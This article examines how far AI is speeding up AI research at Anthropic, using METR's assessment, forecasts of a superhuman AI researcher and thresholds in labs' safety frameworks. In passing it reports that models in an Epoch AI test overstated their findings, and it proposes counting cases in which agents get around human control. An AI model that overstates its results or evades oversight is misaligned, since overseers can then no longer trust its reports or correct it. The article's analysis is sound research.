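The confidence interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's choice of assumptions matters more, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR says the 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

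The result depends heavily on unreleased models. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic built Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might just have been a larger model, in which case later models would fall back towards the old trend. The newer internal models did not fall back, which makes a lasting change more likely.

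The comparison period matters too. METR warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the speedup. Across the industry, though, progress was fast in that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A new way of training models was a more likely cause of that acceleration than AI systems doing research, so a doubling in the pace of progress doesn't necessarily mean that AI is responsible.

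METR nevertheless guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the *current* acceleration. It is confident that the cause isn't faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. But it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of how much of the speedup came from AI.

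Most of this speedup comes from AI helping people. METR reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed from the report

Readers can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

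There are other reasons to be cautious about METR's assessment. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models.

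None of this suggests that the estimate is too high. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which sounded less dramatic than the private version of the same document. The private version put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded it. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

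### From twice the pace to a 1.7-fold acceleration

AI research acceleration is how much faster AI progresses because AI systems help produce it. It should therefore be smaller than METR's twofold figure, which also includes speedup from other causes. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that METR's numbers imply an AI research acceleration of 1.7.

We can get nearly the same number by treating the overall acceleration as several factors multiplied together and giving AI 80% of it on a logarithmic scale:

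*AI research acceleration = overall acceleration ^ AI's share*

With METR's central figures, AI's part of the acceleration is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. It falls to 1.23 if the overall acceleration is only 1.3, and rises to 2.4 if the overall acceleration is 3. METR's range therefore runs from a modest effect to a very large one.

Speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold requires researchers to get much more than 1.7 times as much done, because part of that progress comes from extra chips. Suppose that in a normal year chips provide two doublings of a model's effective computing power and better algorithms provide another two. Going 1.7 times as fast would mean 6.8 doublings a year. AI researchers don't make the chips arrive any sooner, so algorithms would have to provide 4.8 doublings, 2.4 times as many as before.

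Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work 2.4^2, or about 5.8, times as fast to make algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast.

| AI research acceleration | Speed of progress in algorithms | Speed of researchers |
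| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of overall AI progress would at first require researchers' work to go four to nine times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra thinks the required speedup may be about tenfold after several months, though it could be substantially more or less.

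Ten times here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one. No real hiring programme could achieve that, because nine more people for every researcher would get in each other's way and need meetings. So if Cotra is right, AI is already giving Anthropic a speedup it couldn't have bought any other way.

### Forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project had not expected this much acceleration so soon. Its most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier with Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The new estimate is also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very fast progress. All of its forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a lab would choose over the best human team, in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress.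 Before the update, even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They got there by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much AI speeds up software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
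| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model in which acceleration is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives the earliest date because it lets better AI speed up the next round of research. Requiring acceleration to have been only 1.2 times in May 2026 makes the date later, because growth tends to be slower in runs that meet this condition than in the other runs that reach 1.7 times by November.

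The methods agree quite well, but almost all of them start from data about one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR's report was the biggest reason for the update. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. The group also published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and couldn't explain with much confidence why its old model had been wrong.

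It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That forecast is much harder to believe if workers in most jobs rely on experience that a model can get only through wide deployment. This objection doesn't apply to the forecast for AI researchers.

### What people report and what they produce

If Anthropic's researchers work about six times as fast, they should notice the speedup. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, they estimated their personal speedup from its best internal model at about 12 times on average, according to Brinsa. METR is right to treat this as very loose evidence, because people voted by clicking on emoji.

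Technical workers elsewhere report much smaller gains. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 of them, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. Someone who builds a dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days has worked much faster, but the dashboard may not matter. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and two times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

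Even these answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge this, gave the lowest figures of any group. In the first developer trial, people overestimated AI's effect on how long tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven people who said AI had made their work at least ten times more valuable. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also contain too many AI enthusiasts.

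If value at Anthropic rises by half to two thirds as much as speed, as it roughly did in the survey, Anthropic's 12 becomes about six to eight. That is close to the 5.8 in the table above, but both numbers are so uncertain that the match could easily be a coincidence. Survey respondents expected AI to make their work only 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Either Anthropic's staff are getting far more out of AI than most other technical workers, or they are overestimating its benefits far more.

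Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how large the real productivity gain from AI could be, starting with code to avoid relying on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, such as planning and meetings. AI helps her only with coding, and she now writes as much code in a week as she used to in 160 hours. We don't know how she divides her time now, because that depends on whether extra code can substitute for her other work.

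| How well code substitutes for other work | Hours coding now | Speedup per hour of coding | Hours on other work | Total research output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badly | 7 | 23 times | 33 | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 20 | 8 times | 20 | 2.83 times |
| Very well | 38 | 4.2 times | 2 | 3.07 times |

If code is a bad substitute for planning, extra code is of little use without more planning, so she moves most of her time to planning. To write all that code in the seven hours left for it, she must be coding 23 times as fast. If code is a very good substitute, she codes nearly all week, so AI needs to make her only 4.2 times as fast. Her total output is nearly the same in both cases because the larger speedup applies to less valuable work. This match depends on the increase being close to eightfold and would be less exact for a much larger one.

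Kwa then allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which reduces the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the sample was tiny. Adjusting Anthropic's figure for this leaves about 4.4 times as much code and a gain of around two.

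Some of the new code may also be nearly worthless, or people may write it for fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the analysis.

A gain of 2.5 is well below 5.8, but it covers only coding and describes the spring. By the same method as before, it corresponds to an AI research acceleration of about 1.3. Code output had grown from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to eight times in the second quarter. If it kept growing at that rate for two more quarters, it would reach about 26 times, and the simplest version of Kwa's formula would give a gain of about five. An acceleration of 1.7 by November is therefore plausible, but only if code output kept growing as fast as it did in the spring and most of the extra code was useful.

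### Why models still need people to do research

Two studies from 2026 show how far AI was from replacing researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated their findings. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

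Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both of the agents' studies.

This is fairly strong evidence against full automation at the time, and it fits the weak judgment METR found when it asked models to design evaluations. But it is compatible with a large speedup. Suppose a project takes two days of deciding what to do and ten days of building and testing. If AI does the building and testing ten times as fast, the project takes three days instead of 12, even if AI contributes no good ideas. Even with instant building and testing, the project would still take two days unless people or models made decisions faster.

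Labs may also run short of computing power for experiments. If a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a month but its staff can prepare only 50, AI can help it run twice as many. After that, writing code faster doesn't help unless the lab gets more chips or chooses better experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings, but it is also one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

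Extra chips could also explain part of the acceleration so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. This is separate from the power it uses to train its models, which METR ruled out as the cause. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

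*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing power^0.45*

If AI makes a lab's labour four times as productive, its software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the lab also has twice as much computing power for experiments as it would otherwise have bought, progress becomes 2.9 times as fast. An outsider who saw only the faster progress might attribute all of it to AI.

Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%. If that share were exactly half, METR's twofold pace would imply that AI research had accelerated 1.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold. But if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI made them more useful, AI also contributed to the acceleration from those chips. If Tadepalli is right, a government could slow AI progress considerably by limiting computing power for experiments, even if the models kept getting better at research.

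Greenblatt had been sceptical of large speedups for some time. When Anthropic's staff reported in the spring that AI made them four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that AI was very unlikely to be as useful to them as working four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

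### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which the company should take extra precautions. The thresholds for AI research differ mainly in whether they are based on what a model can do or on how fast the company is progressing.

| Company and framework | Threshold for AI research |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |
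| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, another for AI that can replace any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost |

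None of these depends on use in the wider economy, so a company could cross all of them without selling its model to anyone. Some are still impact-based, but the impact is on the company's own research.

Impact-based thresholds like these take time to measure. If progress doubled in speed on 1 January, the company would have made four months' worth of progress at the old rate by the start of March. One unusually large model could produce the same result without any lasting change in pace. Anthropic deals with this partly by counting progress it expects as well as progress it has observed.

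During 2026, Anthropic's account of how close it was to the threshold changed quickly. In April it said that AI was "well short" of doubling its progress, in August that the speedup was still less than twofold, and in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past its early warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

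Cotra's reading depends on what "plausibly because of AI" means. Overall progress has about doubled, so Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, 1.7 isn't enough. Tadepalli's argument would make it even harder to say Anthropic has crossed it, because the policy separates AI's contribution from faster growth in computing power and other inputs.

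Waiting for full automation would be a worse rule. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but based this mainly on other evidence.

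### What outsiders could monitor

Revenue isn't much better than adoption surveys as a sign of automated AI research. In the spring of 2026, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth did.

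Public discoveries might be more informative. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked at whether AI had sped up discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. Anyone can check a proof or a security flaw, but labs are likely to keep their best new training methods secret, so this approach could miss the discoveries that matter most for AI progress.

The most useful figures would have to come from the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published a first set of these figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

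| Measure | What it would help to show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of research tasks that AI does | How close a lab is to full automation | The easy tasks may go first |
| Spending on computing compared with researchers' pay | Whether machines are replacing staff | It also rises if chips get more expensive |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether AI is taking over coding, planning or both | Staff have to record it honestly |
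| Date when most staff get a new model | How far ahead of the public the lab is | Competitors would like to know it too |
| Cases in which agents get around human control | Whether oversight is keeping up | Labs can count only the cases they notice |

Time records would be especially useful for checking Kwa's estimate, because a researcher who produces eight times as much code could now be coding for seven hours a week or for 38. If researchers also started spending less time choosing experiments, and their results stayed as good, that would suggest AI was taking over the judgment it lacked in Epoch AI's test.

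To improve staff surveys, METR also recommends asking about the value of work instead of its speed, and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. Asking the same questions at several labs would show whether Anthropic is unusual, which nobody outside the labs can currently tell.

Outsiders would still have to trust the figures or get someone to check them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see what the company redacted. Checks also need to be quick. METR published its review of the 15 July models on 5 November, nearly four months later. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.
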